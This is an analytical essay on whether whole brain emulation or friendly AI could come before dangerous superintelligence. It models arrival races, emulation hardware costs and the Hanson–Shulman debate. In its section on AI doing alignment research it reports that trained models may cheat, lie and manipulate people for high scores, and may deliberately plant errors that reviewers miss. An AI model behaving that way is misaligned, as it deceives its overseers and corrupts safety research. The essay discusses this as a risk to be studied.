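| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI better than top professionals at an affordable price | 2050, if before 2100 |

These forecasts only approximate the deadline, $D$. Forecasts of AGI leave out the time from AGI to superintelligence, and forecasts of superintelligence don't address whether its makers will have solved the safety problem. Christiano thinks they probably won't have solved it. He told Patel that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

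### A race with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how much the outcome depends on the shape of a forecast as well as its central date. The inputs are invented. Suppose that each technology has the same chance of arriving in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already, and that the three are independent. The average wait is 10 years for dangerous superintelligence, 100 years for friendly AI and 40 years for emulation. The yearly rates are then

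$$r_D = \frac{1}{10} = 0.1, \qquad r_F = \frac{1}{100} = 0.01, \qquad r_E = \frac{1}{40} = 0.025.$$

When rates are constant, each technology's chance of coming first is its share of the total rate, which is 0.135:

$$\frac{0.1}{0.135} \approx 74\%, \qquad \frac{0.01}{0.135} \approx 7\%, \qquad \frac{0.025}{0.135} \approx 19\%.$$

Assuming constant arrival rates, emulation has a respectable chance of arriving before dangerous AI, even though its average wait is four times as long. But that assumption also gives emulation a 39% chance of arriving within 20 years, which hardly anyone who has studied the worm C. elegans would accept.

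Now suppose that emulation is impossible for the first 20 years and that its average wait is still 40. After year 20 it must arrive in another 20 years on average, so its rate is 0.05. Until then only the other two can arrive, at a combined rate of 0.11. The chance that neither has done so by year 20 is

$$e^{-0.11 \times 20} = e^{-2.2} \approx 11\%.$$

In 89% of cases, dangerous or friendly AI arrives before emulation becomes possible. Dangerous AI comes first in ten elevenths of these, or about 81% of all cases, and friendly AI comes first in about 8%. In the remaining 11%, the total arrival rate rises to 0.16 once emulation is possible. Emulation accounts for 0.05 of that rate, or 31%, so it comes first in about 3.5% of all cases. With the later arrivals included, dangerous AI comes first in 88% of all cases and friendly AI in 9%.

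Emulation's chance of coming first has fallen from 19% to 3.5%, although its average arrival date hasn't changed. With a constant arrival rate, the average wait would have to rise to about 250 years to produce the same fall. The chance of arriving early matters most, because AI will usually have arrived by another route before the later dates.

The same reasoning applies to friendly AI. Its 9% chance of winning this race comes mostly from the possibility that somebody solves the problem within the first few years. If friendly AI needs at least 25 years, as it would if one of Soares's long serial pieces exists, that chance falls to about 0.5% with the same average wait of 100 years.

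Replacing the ten-year average for dangerous AI with rates based on actual forecasts makes the results of the race very different. This table keeps the 20-year delay for emulation and a constant rate for friendly AI.

| Chance of dangerous AI | Dangerous AI first | Friendly AI first | Emulation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 every year (Christiano's figure for the next year) | 98% | 2% | Less than 0.01% |
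| Average wait of 10 years | 88% | 9% | 3.5% |
| 40% by 2050 (the expert panel's AGI forecast) | 46% | 21% | 33% |

The top row extends Christiano's figure well beyond the year he gave it for, and both the top and bottom rows assume that nobody makes the AI safe. Even so, they show that estimates of emulation's chances depend more on assumptions about AI than on assumptions about microscopes. Someone who holds the expert panel's view can reasonably treat emulation as a contender, but someone who agrees with Christiano can't unless AI lets people build an emulation sooner.

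That exception matters because the three waiting times are not really independent. An AI good enough to bring the deadline close would also be good enough to do research.

### If AI does the neuroscience

One question in the 2026 memo on emulation is how soon an emulation could follow if AGI arrived tomorrow. Very capable AI would take over the work that is mostly thinking or computing, such as tracing neurons through images and designing experiments. The schedule would then depend on living cells and physical equipment.

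| Step | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalization | 3–12 months | Neurons in a dish need 1–3 months to mature before each batch of experiments |
| Mouse validation | 2–4 months | A team must scan a mouse, emulate it and compare its behaviour, then correct mistakes |
| Human scan | 2–4 months | Technicians must prepare, stain and image a whole brain |

Functionalization could take as little as three to six months if computer simulations of molecules supply most of the rules. Researchers would still need one batch of neurons to derive the rules and another to check them. If the simulations aren't good enough, the work could take three or four batches and up to a year, according to the memo.

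The steps have to be done largely in sequence. Researchers can't test a mouse emulation without some rules for running it, and they shouldn't cut up a volunteer's brain until the mouse emulation works. Added together, the steps take between 7 and 20 months. The memo gives an optimistic total of about six months, which requires a little overlap and success at the first attempt, and a realistic total of more than a year.

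Scanning a human brain quickly would require an industry that doesn't exist. The low estimate of 16,000 microscopes was for a scan lasting a year, so a three-month scan would need about 64,000. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. Technicians or robots would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks, and each would spend four or five days in chemical preparation and imaging. The parts for 64,000 microscopes might cost $3 billion to $6 billion. AI companies could afford that, but someone would have to order the parts well before knowing whether the mouse emulation works.

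AI can do little to shorten the wait for cells to grow. According to Inc. Russia, AI is speeding up theory in physics, chemistry and biology, but real experiments still take as long as before. A careful team would also want to wait and see whether an emulation keeps its character over time. At five times human speed, roughly the plausible maximum given in the memo, observing a year of an emulation's life would take more than two months. The memo also suggests that a cautious programme might emulate several intermediate species, such as monkeys, before a human.

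A more basic problem is that the schedule starts at AGI but relies on AI that is, in the memo's words, superintelligent to remove all the non-physical obstacles. AI at the level of a good human neuroscientist would help enormously, but it would still leave researchers arguing about learning rules that good human neuroscientists have failed to work out. If the quick schedule needs superintelligence, emulation arrives too late to help meet the deadline.

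### If AI does the alignment research

Alignment research needs no tissue, so AI could speed it up sooner and by more than it could speed up whole brain emulation. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to use AI this way, and Leike still relies on the idea. Patel describes Christiano as having a similar hope, that better training will help for the next few generations of models and that the AIs will then work out how to control a superintelligence during the intelligence explosion.

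AI already does a good deal of research on AI. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which people still supervised. METR found that the best contributions still come from people, so the remaining 74% probably includes much of the most important work.

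For alignment, the obstacle is likely to be checking. An AI that does research a hundred times as fast as people doesn't make a project finish a hundred times as soon if people must still judge the results. If $h$ is the share of the work that only people can do, and AI does the rest $k$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$s = \frac{1}{h + (1 - h)/k}.$$

With $h$ at 10% and $k$ at 100, the factor is only about 9. A problem that would have taken people 50 years, the low end of Muehlhauser's range, would take about five and a half years. Finishing it in 18 months would require people's share of the work to be at most 3%, even if AI did the rest instantly.

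The obvious remedy is to let AI do the checking too. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's prediction that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI systems. Those systems may be able to hide what they are doing.

Mathematics shows what AI can achieve in research when results are easy to check. According to Inc. Russia, in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within a week, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed a series of independent technical checks. Mathematicians still had to understand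 the result, and the institute that offers a prize for a proof had not accepted it.

No such checker exists for alignment. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but someone has to decide whether that statement, if true, would make an AI safe. The mathematicians at least had a conjecture whose statement people had agreed on for more than 150 years. Alignment researchers often can't write their claims precisely enough for a computer to check.

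It also matters whether an AI makes mistakes by accident or on purpose. Suppose an AI delivers 200 results, ten of them wrong, and human reviewers catch 80% of errors. If the errors are accidental, about two get through. But an AI that was trying to mislead its reviewers and knew what they tend to miss could make ten errors of that kind, and all ten would get through. The reviewers would find nothing wrong and might conclude that the work was unusually good.

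Some evidence suggests that training can push AI in this direction. In his Hinton Lectures, Christiano argued that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and will increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Even without a long-term plan to take over the world, a model would spoil its alignment research by favouring results that please the reviewer over results that are true.

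Leike answers that people need only make one model trustworthy enough to help with the next, which then helps with the one after that. But this makes each generation depend on the previous one, so the chances multiply. If ten generations each have a 95% chance of going well, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. These numbers are invented, and a mistake that people notice in time need not be fatal. The blogger thezvi, summarising the AI Futures Project's work, writes that AI researchers could also become more misaligned with each cycle of development.

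Automated alignment research can probably produce many useful experiments. For example, developers can already measure whether a new training method reduces blackmail in staged tests, and AI could try thousands of methods. Whether it can finish friendly AI depends on questions whose answers nobody yet knows how to grade.

### Is there time between AGI and superintelligence?

Both of these hopes depend on a period in which AI can do the research but isn't yet powerful enough to be the danger. The length of that period is very uncertain. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They calculated that at that pace the same transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also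 expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would lengthen the transition, before accounting for AI's own help with the research. By July 2026 they had raised the 65% to about 75%, and they then shortened their forecasts further because of the METR report.

On the fast forecasts, a year and a half is too short for emulation unless somebody lengthens the period. The memo's schedule looks short enough to fit, but work on emulation would start partway through. An AI can be a superb programmer, or even a superhuman AI researcher, and still know too little about growing neurons or staining tissue to run a neuroscience programme. By the time it can do both AI research and neuroscience as well as human experts, much of the year and a half may have gone, and the emulation would still need at least six months and probably more than a year.

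The period between AGI and superintelligence could be long enough for the memo's schedule if Naam is right that AI struggles with messy real work. AI research is messy too, so the period might last years. Metaculus forecasters put four years between a weakly general AI and the first general AI system, so many of them may expect gradual progress. But the same messiness would make it harder for AI to speed up neuroscience, so the memo's schedule would get longer too.

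Alignment research suits this period better than emulation does because it can start at once. An AI that can improve AI models can also run alignment experiments on them, without the factory of microscopes that emulation needs. But companies can use the same AI just as early to make AI more powerful, and, as with emulated researchers, speeding up safety and capability research equally does not help safety. Capability research may even speed up more, because it takes longer to confirm that an AI is safe than that it is capable.

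### What a pause would change

A pause in AI development would directly postpone the deadline. In the invented race with the 20-year delay for emulation, suppose governments stop dangerous AI from arriving while other research continues at its ordinary pace. A five-year pause reduces the chance that dangerous AI comes first from 88% to 81%, and raises emulation's chance from 3.5% to 6% and friendly AI's from 9% to 13%. With a 20-year pause, the chances are 51% for dangerous AI, 26% for emulation and 23% for friendly AI. With a 40-year pause, they are 15%, 55% and 29%.

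These figures assume that the danger resumes at its old rate after the pause. The rate might be higher, because chips and ideas could accumulate during the pause. The figures also assume that the pause is certain to last. If a pause had a one in twelve chance of collapsing each month, it would have only about a 35% chance of lasting a year.

The timing of the pause matters as much as its length. If it began now, neuroscientists would have only today's AI tools, so emulation would still take decades. If it began after AGI, it could be much shorter, because emulation would take a year or two on the memo's schedule, provided that AI keeps working on neuroscience while nobody uses it to build better AI. According to the memo, emulation is most likely to be useful in this situation, but whether that justifies funding it beforehand is a separate question.

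But a pause after AGI would probably be the hardest to keep. Christiano told Patel that slowing down in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be painful because AI companies' security is too weak. If a company held back a very powerful AI, somebody could steal it or the methods for making it. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their algorithms now, until they can protect their models and research secrets. Lifland and colleagues also call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, partly because they expect that China could steal the methods for building a superhuman AI researcher.

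Some of the people who would have to agree to a slowdown are at least willing to discuss one. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump did not.

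## How long from the first emulation to superintelligence?

Estimates of $G$, the gap between the first human emulation and superintelligence, run from weeks to decades. An emulation starts out only as intelligent as the person it copies. To get from there to superintelligence, its owners can run it faster than a living brain, make many copies of it, alter it to make it more intelligent, or have it design AI.

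Speeding up and copying emulations matters mainly because a larger or faster-thinking team of them will finish altering brains or designing AI sooner. How much sooner depends largely on how many computers exist when the first emulation runs. Speed and copying don't produce superintelligence by themselves, although a good physicist who did a thousand years of thinking in one calendar year might be hard to tell from a superintelligence.

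### The computers already waiting

Salamon and Shulman pointed out that if software is the last ingredient to arrive, hardware may pile up for years beforehand, and the first digital mind can then spread across it as fast as a computer copies a file. People who write about AI call this stock of waiting computers a hardware overhang. Let $H$ be the computing power that the owners of an emulation can get hold of, and $c$ the amount that one emulation needs at human speed. If the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, the number of copies $n$ and their speed $v$ must satisfy

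$$n\,v \le \frac{H}{c}.$$

If $H/c$ is 1,000, the owners can run a thousand copies at human speed or ten copies at a hundred times human speed.

The size of the overhang depends on which part of emulation is ready last. If it is hardware, as it was in 56% of the successful futures in Sandberg's model, the first emulation fills the biggest machine its builders can afford and $H/c$ is about 1. Suppose the hardware is ready but neuroscientists need another twenty years to work out how synapses change. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years in the meantime, the same budget will pay for about a thousand copies as soon as the first emulation works.

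The economist James Miller described a case with no overhang in a 2008 online debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). A group with $300 million rents $3 billion worth of computers at off-peak times for a thousand hours. Its emulation needs ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one, so the money buys about four days of human thought. The group would make history, but four days is too short to get any work done. With the same two-year doubling, it would wait almost seven years before it could afford to run the emulation at human speed. Miller expected governments to see what was coming and spend trillions to get there first, which would shorten the wait.

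### Hanson's year or two

*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) is the most detailed account of what might follow the first emulation. It assumes that emulations become cheap before any other AI reaches human level, and applies standard economics to the result. The world economy would double in less than a month, compared with roughly fifteen years now, and the era of emulations would last a year or two.

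Hanson reaches these figures partly by extrapolating from history. He counts three eras so far, of foragers, farmers and industry. Each grew faster than the one before, while the total number of people who lived in each was similar. Three eras are not much to extrapolate from, but he also uses the time today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods, which again suggests a doubling time of a few weeks. The present economy can't grow that fast because workers take two decades to raise and train, whereas a factory could make the hardware for an emulated worker as quickly as it makes other machines. Hanson therefore attributes the growth mostly to making workers quickly, and thinks having them think faster would add little.

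Hanson still expects emulations to think quickly, typically at about 1,000 times human speed, so an emulation would live through a thousand years in one calendar year. In an exchange on Econlib (2016) about what this means for ordinary people, Bryan Caplan, another economist, argued that if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance in one human year would be around 40%. This implies about a hundred generations a year. Hanson replied that he couldn't offer as much reassurance as Caplan had taken him to be offering. Even if people survived "the year or two that comprises the age of em", he could say little about what came afterwards.

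That year or two is the length of an era, and Hanson doesn't claim that superintelligence is what ends it. He came closer to estimating $G$ when he replied to readers who thought that emulated researchers would produce ordinary AI within hours. At past rates of progress, he reckoned, AI research needed about three more centuries to reach human level, or twenty doublings of the economy. If emulations arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain, and an economy that doubles every month gets through them in ten months. In the notation used earlier, $D - E$ is 150 years and the speed-up $s$ is 180, since a month is 1/180 of fifteen years:

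$$G = \frac{D - E}{s} = \frac{150}{180} \text{ years} = 10 \text{ months}.$$

The interval would be twice as long if half of the growth came from making more emulations and only half from better ideas.

Hanson's opponents calculated that a million researchers, each a hundred times as good as today's average researcher and running a million times as fast, would make progress a hundred billion times faster than a thousand researchers do now. They would finish three centuries of work in a tenth of a second. Hanson replied that these million researchers would cost as much to run as a trillion emulations at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them. He also argued that research has diminishing returns. Where economists have measured it, progress seems to grow roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, so a thousand times as many people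 would make it only about 32 times as fast.

These are good objections to the tenth of a second, but the ten months is still doubtful, because its weakest input is the assumption that three centuries of ordinary research remain. One reader has since commented that the reply aged badly, and almost every forecast in the last section leaves AI years or decades away. If ten years of ordinary research remain when the first emulation runs, the same formula gives $G$ as about 20 days. That is too short to take literally, since an economy can't start doubling monthly on the day the first emulation runs, and an advanced chip currently takes around three months to make. But it shows that Hanson's interval was long because he thought AI was very hard, even though his assumptions about emulations would make it short.

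### Shulman's faster case

In the 2008 debate, Hanson expected the first successful project to be no more than about a year ahead of its rivals. He expected it to concentrate on cutting costs, and thought that savings of several orders of magnitude would be easy to find but further savings would be hard. Regulators and customers might then need months or years to get used to the product.

Carl Shulman replied that the leading project would gain more from using its emulations itself than from selling them. By the time they are worth selling, running a copy of one of the project's own engineers costs less than hiring a new one. The project can also have one copy study an unfamiliar subject at high speed, then duplicate that copy as often as it likes. Hardware is then the only limit. A government could supply it by handing over a large share of the nation's data centres. A private firm could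 raise money for it by selling music, games and books through an ordinary website without mentioning who made them, or by approaching a few dozen billionaires anonymously.

Shulman put the argument as an equation. Let $K$ be the researcher-years that people and emulations have so far spent on improving the design, $h$ the project's hardware, and $e$ the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

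$$\frac{dK}{dt} = h\,e(K).$$

Better designs make emulations cheaper, which allows more of them to work on better designs. Shulman thought that steady growth would require $e$ to take a very particular form, and that a project with ten times the hardware would see an explosion instead. In this equation, however, ten times the hardware only makes the same history unfold ten times as fast. Whether progress explodes depends on $e$. If each doubling of $K$ more than doubles $e$, each doubling takes less time than the last. If $e$ less than doubles, as Hanson's diminishing returns suggest, each doubling takes longer.

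Progress could still be very fast. If the first emulation took 10,000 researcher-years to build, a million copies of it working at human speed would do that much work in under four days.

In Shulman's most extreme version, a government scans only people chosen for their ability, expertise and loyalty. It tests copies of them exhaustively and regularly replaces working copies with saved ones, so their loyalties can't drift. Within days the copies begin building new industry. He asked whether Hanson really believed that somebody who could study for a hundred years in eight hours, then split into a million copies running a thousand times as fast as a human, would fail to build a superhuman AI within a month. Studying that fast would mean running about 110,000 times as fast as a human, and the copies would do about 83 million years of work in the month.

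Shulman later added ways to get more work from each copy. A project could save an emulation's state when it is most alert and start every short task from that state, which might raise output severalfold. It could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies and train the next batch with the methods that worked best.

Yudkowsky took Shulman's side, arguing that whoever has the cheapest emulations gets the cheapest research. Hanson replied that this overlooked opportunity cost. If an emulated engineer could earn a million dollars working for somebody else, using it in-house costs the project that million. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Hanson also doubted that copies of one person would stay united, given how often twins fight and ideological movements split.

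The point about opportunity cost is sound, but it assumes that the project can sell its emulations' labour without losing anything else. Shulman answered that rivals will copy the technology once it is on the market. A project that expects its design to be far more valuable in a few months has good reason to wait, and keeping a secret that long is not unusual. If research by a million copies goes as fast as he thought, a lead of a few months is enough.

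Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's easy savings because he thought anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times cheaper to run, without driving it insane, would understand it well enough to make it smarter. If so, the slow case would be much shorter, because the research that made emulations affordable would also improve them. But some savings don't require that understanding. According to the 2026 memo on emulation, a program that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it needs 10 to 50 times less computation than one that updates every synapse continually, and programmers can write it without knowing what any of the synapses do.

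### Altering brains and designing AI

Researchers might be able to improve an emulated brain without understanding how it works. An essay on an AI safety forum proposed using evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes, keep the versions that do best, and repeat. Most random changes to a brain would damage it, so the search would produce many broken copies. But the survivors of each round would be slightly more intelligent, and eventually one might work out how to improve itself directly.

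The essay raised the concern that the emulations' values might change along the way, since a search that rewards intelligence does nothing to preserve kindness. One suggested remedy was to leave a long time between rounds, so that each generation could work out how to make the next round safer. Another was to stop once the emulations were a little cleverer than people and have them work on friendly AI. Either would require restraint from everybody who had the technology, so the essay favoured tight regulation or a monopoly. The volunteers might also be incautious, since they would have accepted a risky scan that destroys the brain and agreed to the creation and deletion of many damaged versions of themselves.

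The essay gave no dates, but it identified testing as a limit on the pace. Unless researchers find a quick test of intelligence, they will have to give each altered brain time to attempt something difficult. Suppose that takes one year of the emulation's own time. At five times human speed, each generation lasts 73 days and thirty generations take six years. At a thousand times human speed, all thirty take 11 days. Running an emulation on present hardware costs roughly $40,000 an hour. At that price, testing a thousand candidates at the slower speed would cost about $70 billion per generation, and even a rich government would probably look for a cheaper method.

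Salamon and Shulman compared the brain to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that nobody can change one part without disturbing others. They still thought that people could try variations on it, because evolution had done so. Hanson also thinks the brain is badly tangled, and he expects only a limited set of useful tweaks. Whether trying variations would work at all is an open question.

Emulations might also design an AI from scratch. Salamon and Shulman argued that if human researchers can build AGI, emulated ones can build it sooner. Their advantage is limited because speeding up an emulation doesn't speed up the computers it works with. A training run that takes three months would last 250 years for a researcher thinking a thousand times as fast as a person. The researcher could do a lot of theory in the meantime, but modern AI has come mostly from experiments. The emulations would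 also need the same chips to run their own brains.

In an older online discussion, one commenter guessed that once emulation worked, the expected time to catastrophe would shrink from "decades-centuries to years", through faster AGI research, experiments on altered brains, and large systems built out of many emulations. The commenter still expected decades if emulation came early, when hardware could support only a few copies or slow ones. The commenter gave no calculation for either figure, but was right to make an exception for scarce hardware.

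### What one emulation needs in 2026

The 2026 memo calculates $c$ in H100s, AI chips that each hold 80 gigabytes of memory. One emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 of them, at a cost of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and could run at up to about five times human speed.

Memory determines how many chips an emulation needs. A brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and the computer must store each one's strength, connections and recent history, which the emulation needs in order to learn. These records take up about 3.5 petabytes, which would fill roughly 40,000 chips. The lower figures depend on leaving out many of the weakest synapses without changing the person, which nobody has shown to be possible in a realistic brain simulation. Arithmetic is a smaller problem because most neurons are silent at any moment and a well-written program can skip them, though it must still keep all their synapses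 ready in memory.

Communication limits the speed. The simulation moves forward in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and every chip must finish one step before any chip starts the next. At $N$ times human speed, each step can last only

$$\frac{100}{N} \text{ microseconds.}$$

If 20,000 chips run the emulation, each simulates about 4.3 million neurons and needs 11 microseconds per step for the arithmetic. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves nine for messages between chips. At ten times human speed, a step lasts only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the arithmetic alone.

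Even five times human speed may be too optimistic. When a neuron fires, the chips have to fetch and update the records of around 2,000 synapses scattered across memory. The memo puts this traffic at 10 to 15 petabytes per second for a whole brain at human speed. Twenty thousand H100s can move at most 60 petabytes per second, but the memo estimates that scattered data gets only 10 to 30% of that, or 6 to 18 petabytes per second. The chips would therefore run the emulation at roughly human speed, or perhaps two or three times that if they could skip the weak synapses.

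These numbers are strong evidence against a rapid transition. The forecast used in the memo is that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, that is enough for 5,000 emulations if people stop using AI altogether, or fifty if emulations get 1% of the chips. Fifty emulations running at human speed would take 200 years to do the 10,000 researcher-years of work that Shulman's million could do in four days.

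The emulations would also be too expensive to compete with human workers. At one to five times human speed, an hour of an emulation's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times what a senior professional earns. If prices halved every two years, it would take 11 to 15 years for the emulation to become as cheap as the professional. Hanson's boom starts only when emulated labour is cheaper than human labour, so if hardware is the last required technology to arrive, that delay comes on top of his year or two. A government that wanted emulations for strategic reasons might not care about the price, but it would still be short of chips.

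### Would those limits hold in the 2040s?

The H100 went on sale in 2022, and the first human emulation is unlikely before the late 2040s. If the cost of running an emulation halves every two years, $40,000 an hour falls to about $40 after twenty years, well below a professional's wage. If it halves every three years, it falls to about $400, and if every five years, to $2,500. The slower declines seem more likely, because emulations mostly need memory, and the price of memory has generally fallen more slowly than the price of arithmetic.

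The number of copies depends on the world's stock of chips. A million emulations at human speed need the equivalent of 20 billion H100s. If the stock doubles every two years, by 2047 it will be a thousand times larger than in 2027, and a government that seized a fifth of it could run that many emulations. Better programs could bring that date forward. The memo cites an estimate that a computer could do the brain's useful work with about a thousandth of the computation that a biologically detailed simulation needs, though nobody knows how to achieve this while preserving a particular person. Shulman's figure of a million copies is therefore a reasonable guess for the middle of the century if neuroscience is the bottleneck for emulation, but not if hardware is.

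Speed is harder to increase. The table below starts from 20,000 H100s running one emulation at about human speed, and assumes that the chips spend half of each step on arithmetic and half on exchanging messages.

| Speed | Length of one step | Arithmetic needed | Memory traffic needed | Distance light travels through fibre in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times human | 20 microseconds | About the same | 5 times as much | 4 km |
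| 100 times | 1 microsecond | About 20 times as much | 100 times as much | 200 m |
| 1,000 times | 0.1 microseconds | About 200 times as much | 1,000 times as much | 20 m |

More spending can speed up an emulation's arithmetic and memory traffic. If engineers spread one brain over a hundred times as many chips, each chip handles a hundredth as many synapses, and cost rises in proportion to speed, as Hanson assumes. But signals between chips can't travel faster than light, and using more chips means signals have further to travel.

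At a hundred times human speed, a message could cross a large building within one step, though a single round trip on today's networks would take the whole microsecond. At a thousand times, the machine would have to be smaller than the halls that now hold 20,000 chips. But because a signal usually takes about a millisecond to get from one neuron to the next, chips could exchange messages every ten steps instead of every step. At a thousand times human speed, a message could then travel 200 metres in the time available. No law of physics rules out Hanson's typical speed, but reaching it would probably take a machine built for emulation, with memory and arithmetic packed closely together and a much faster network.

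Such a machine probably won't exist when the first emulation runs. Companies will keep making general-purpose AI chips whether or not anyone emulates a brain, but they have little reason to build a fast emulation computer before there is an emulation to run on it, and they wouldn't know which details of a neuron it had to handle. The overhang will therefore probably allow many copies long before it allows very fast ones. Emulations in the late 2040s might run at ten or perhaps fifty times human speed at first, and reach a thousand times only after engineers had spent several years on new hardware, with or without help from emulations.

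This weakens the most dramatic versions of Shulman's case, because a million copies running at human speed could do a million experiments in parallel, but work that requires a century of consecutive thinking would still take them a century.

### Emulation before AGI, or after it

If AGI comes first, emulations will probably play little part in creating superintelligence. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. The memo's author expects purpose-built AI to remain cheaper and better at nearly all intellectual work. He or she also thinks an altered human brain would be a worse starting point for superintelligence than an AI, because AI is easier to modify and its makers understand its workings better. Superintelligence might exist before the first emulation, in which case $G$ is negative. Otherwise AI developers will decide how long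 the gap is. It could last for years only if governments banned their work and kept the ban in force, and emulations would then have until the ban failed.

If emulation comes first, $G$ depends on how much ordinary research remains before superintelligence and how much emulations speed it up. The next table applies the formula $(D - E)/s$ to illustrative values. The first column of results uses the memo's top speed, the middle one is close to what the commenter's "years" implies, and the last uses Hanson's monthly doubling.

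| Ordinary research left | 5 times as fast | 30 times as fast | 180 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 years | 30 years | 5 years | 10 months |
| 50 years | 10 years | 20 months | 3 months |
| 10 years | 2 years | 4 months | 3 weeks |

The periods in the table all assume that emulations take over the research immediately. If there were only fifty expensive copies, they would hardly change its pace, and the periods would start only when hardware became cheap enough to run emulations in large numbers.

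Which row and column to use depends a good deal on why AGI has not arrived by then. If AI turned out to need far more computing power than anybody had, there would be little spare hardware for emulations either, and the gap could easily be ten years or more. If AI researchers had plenty of chips but lacked some essential idea, there could be many emulations from the start, and everyone would have a working human brain to study in perfect detail. That could shorten the gap to a year or two, even if much ordinary research seemed to remain.

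The gap might be shortest if governments had banned AGI for decades. Developers would already know most of what they needed, leaving emulated researchers very little to discover, and a large stock of chips might already be in use for other work. Superintelligence could therefore arrive within months of the ban breaking down.

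## Could emulated researchers finish friendly AI in the time they would have?

In their talk, Salamon and Shulman explained how a short lead in emulation could give researchers much more time to work on safety. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before any other country. If one group had a four-year lead in emulation and enough hardware to run its emulations at a thousand times human speed, its emulated researchers would have four thousand subjective years to design safety measures before anyone else had an emulation.

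Emulated researchers would also start with human values, and their computers would seem slow to them. At a thousand times human speed, an hour of an experimental AI's activity would last about six weeks for them, so they could follow what it did and stop it. Salamon and Shulman illustrated this with "Moore's Law of Mad Science", Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Emulations would speed up along with the computers, so the drop would stop from their point of view.

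Salamon added in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that fast emulations would have far more thinking time for each unit of computing power, which would give them reason to work out how an AI should function instead of finding a design by brute force. All these advantages are smaller if the emulations run more slowly. At five times human speed, emulated overseers experience only five hours for each hour the AI runs, and the AI may think faster than they do.

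### Twenty years or four thousand

The thinking time $T$ of one emulated researcher is the lead $L$ multiplied by the speed $v$:

$$T = L\,v.$$

With a four-year lead, emulated researchers would have 4,000 years to work at a thousand times human speed, but only 20 years at five times, the top speed in the 2026 memo. Muehlhauser guessed that capable people would need 50 to 150 years to work out friendly AI. By that guess, the faster emulations would have at least 26 times as long as necessary, and the slower ones at most 40% of the time they needed.

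| Lead | 5 times human speed | 30 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.5 years | 15 years | 500 years |
| 1 year | 5 years | 30 years | 1,000 years |
| 4 years | 20 years | 120 years | 4,000 years |
| 10 years | 50 years | 300 years | 10,000 years |

The first emulations might run at ten to fifty times human speed if they arrive in the late 2040s. A four-year lead would then give emulated researchers 40 to 200 subjective years, which is close to Muehlhauser's whole range, so they might or might not finish. Hanson expected a lead of at most one year, which would give them 10 to 50 years, probably too few.

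Emulated researchers would also inherit whatever people had already finished. If people had started on the right problems in 2013 and the first emulation ran in 2048, people would have done 35 of the 50 to 150 years of work, leaving 15 to 115. Twenty years of thinking by the emulations would then be enough if the optimistic estimate is right. But if MIRI is right that most alignment research has avoided the hard part, people may leave nearly all of the work to the emulations.

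AI progress can also shorten the time gained from a lead over other emulation projects. If AI companies are two years from a dangerous superintelligence when the first emulation runs, a four-year lead gives the emulated researchers only two years. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, thought that the kinds of human enhancement now on offer could keep up with AGI for no more than a few weeks or months, because AI would keep improving while brains stayed much the same. He also expected advanced AGI to be able to develop whole brain emulation quickly. Researchers emulated that way would arrive too late to help make the first AGI safe.

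### Copies, experiments and very long careers

Muehlhauser's range describes a group of people working on the problem, and one emulation working alone might take much longer. Soares's toy model, with its 1,000 person-years of work and its pieces that take at least 25 years each, shows how far extra copies could help. With $n$ emulations running at speed $v$, the project takes

$$\frac{1}{v}\max\left(25,\ \frac{1000}{n}\right) \text{ years.}$$

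At five times human speed, forty emulations need five years. Forty thousand need just as long, so either group would finish a year after a four-year lead ends. At a thousand times human speed, forty emulations finish in nine days, and one alone finishes in a year.

Copies of one person also share that person's education and blind spots, so twenty copies working on a problem would not make twenty independent attempts, and a copy that reviews another copy's argument may overlook the same gap. To get a variety of approaches, a project would have to scan many different people, and scanning would destroy each person's brain.

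The multiplication also leaves out waiting. Suppose the project would take ordinary researchers $W$ years, and a share $x$ of that time goes on training runs, deliveries and other things that don't speed up when the researchers think faster. The emulations then need

$$W\left(x + \frac{1-x}{v}\right) \text{ years.}$$

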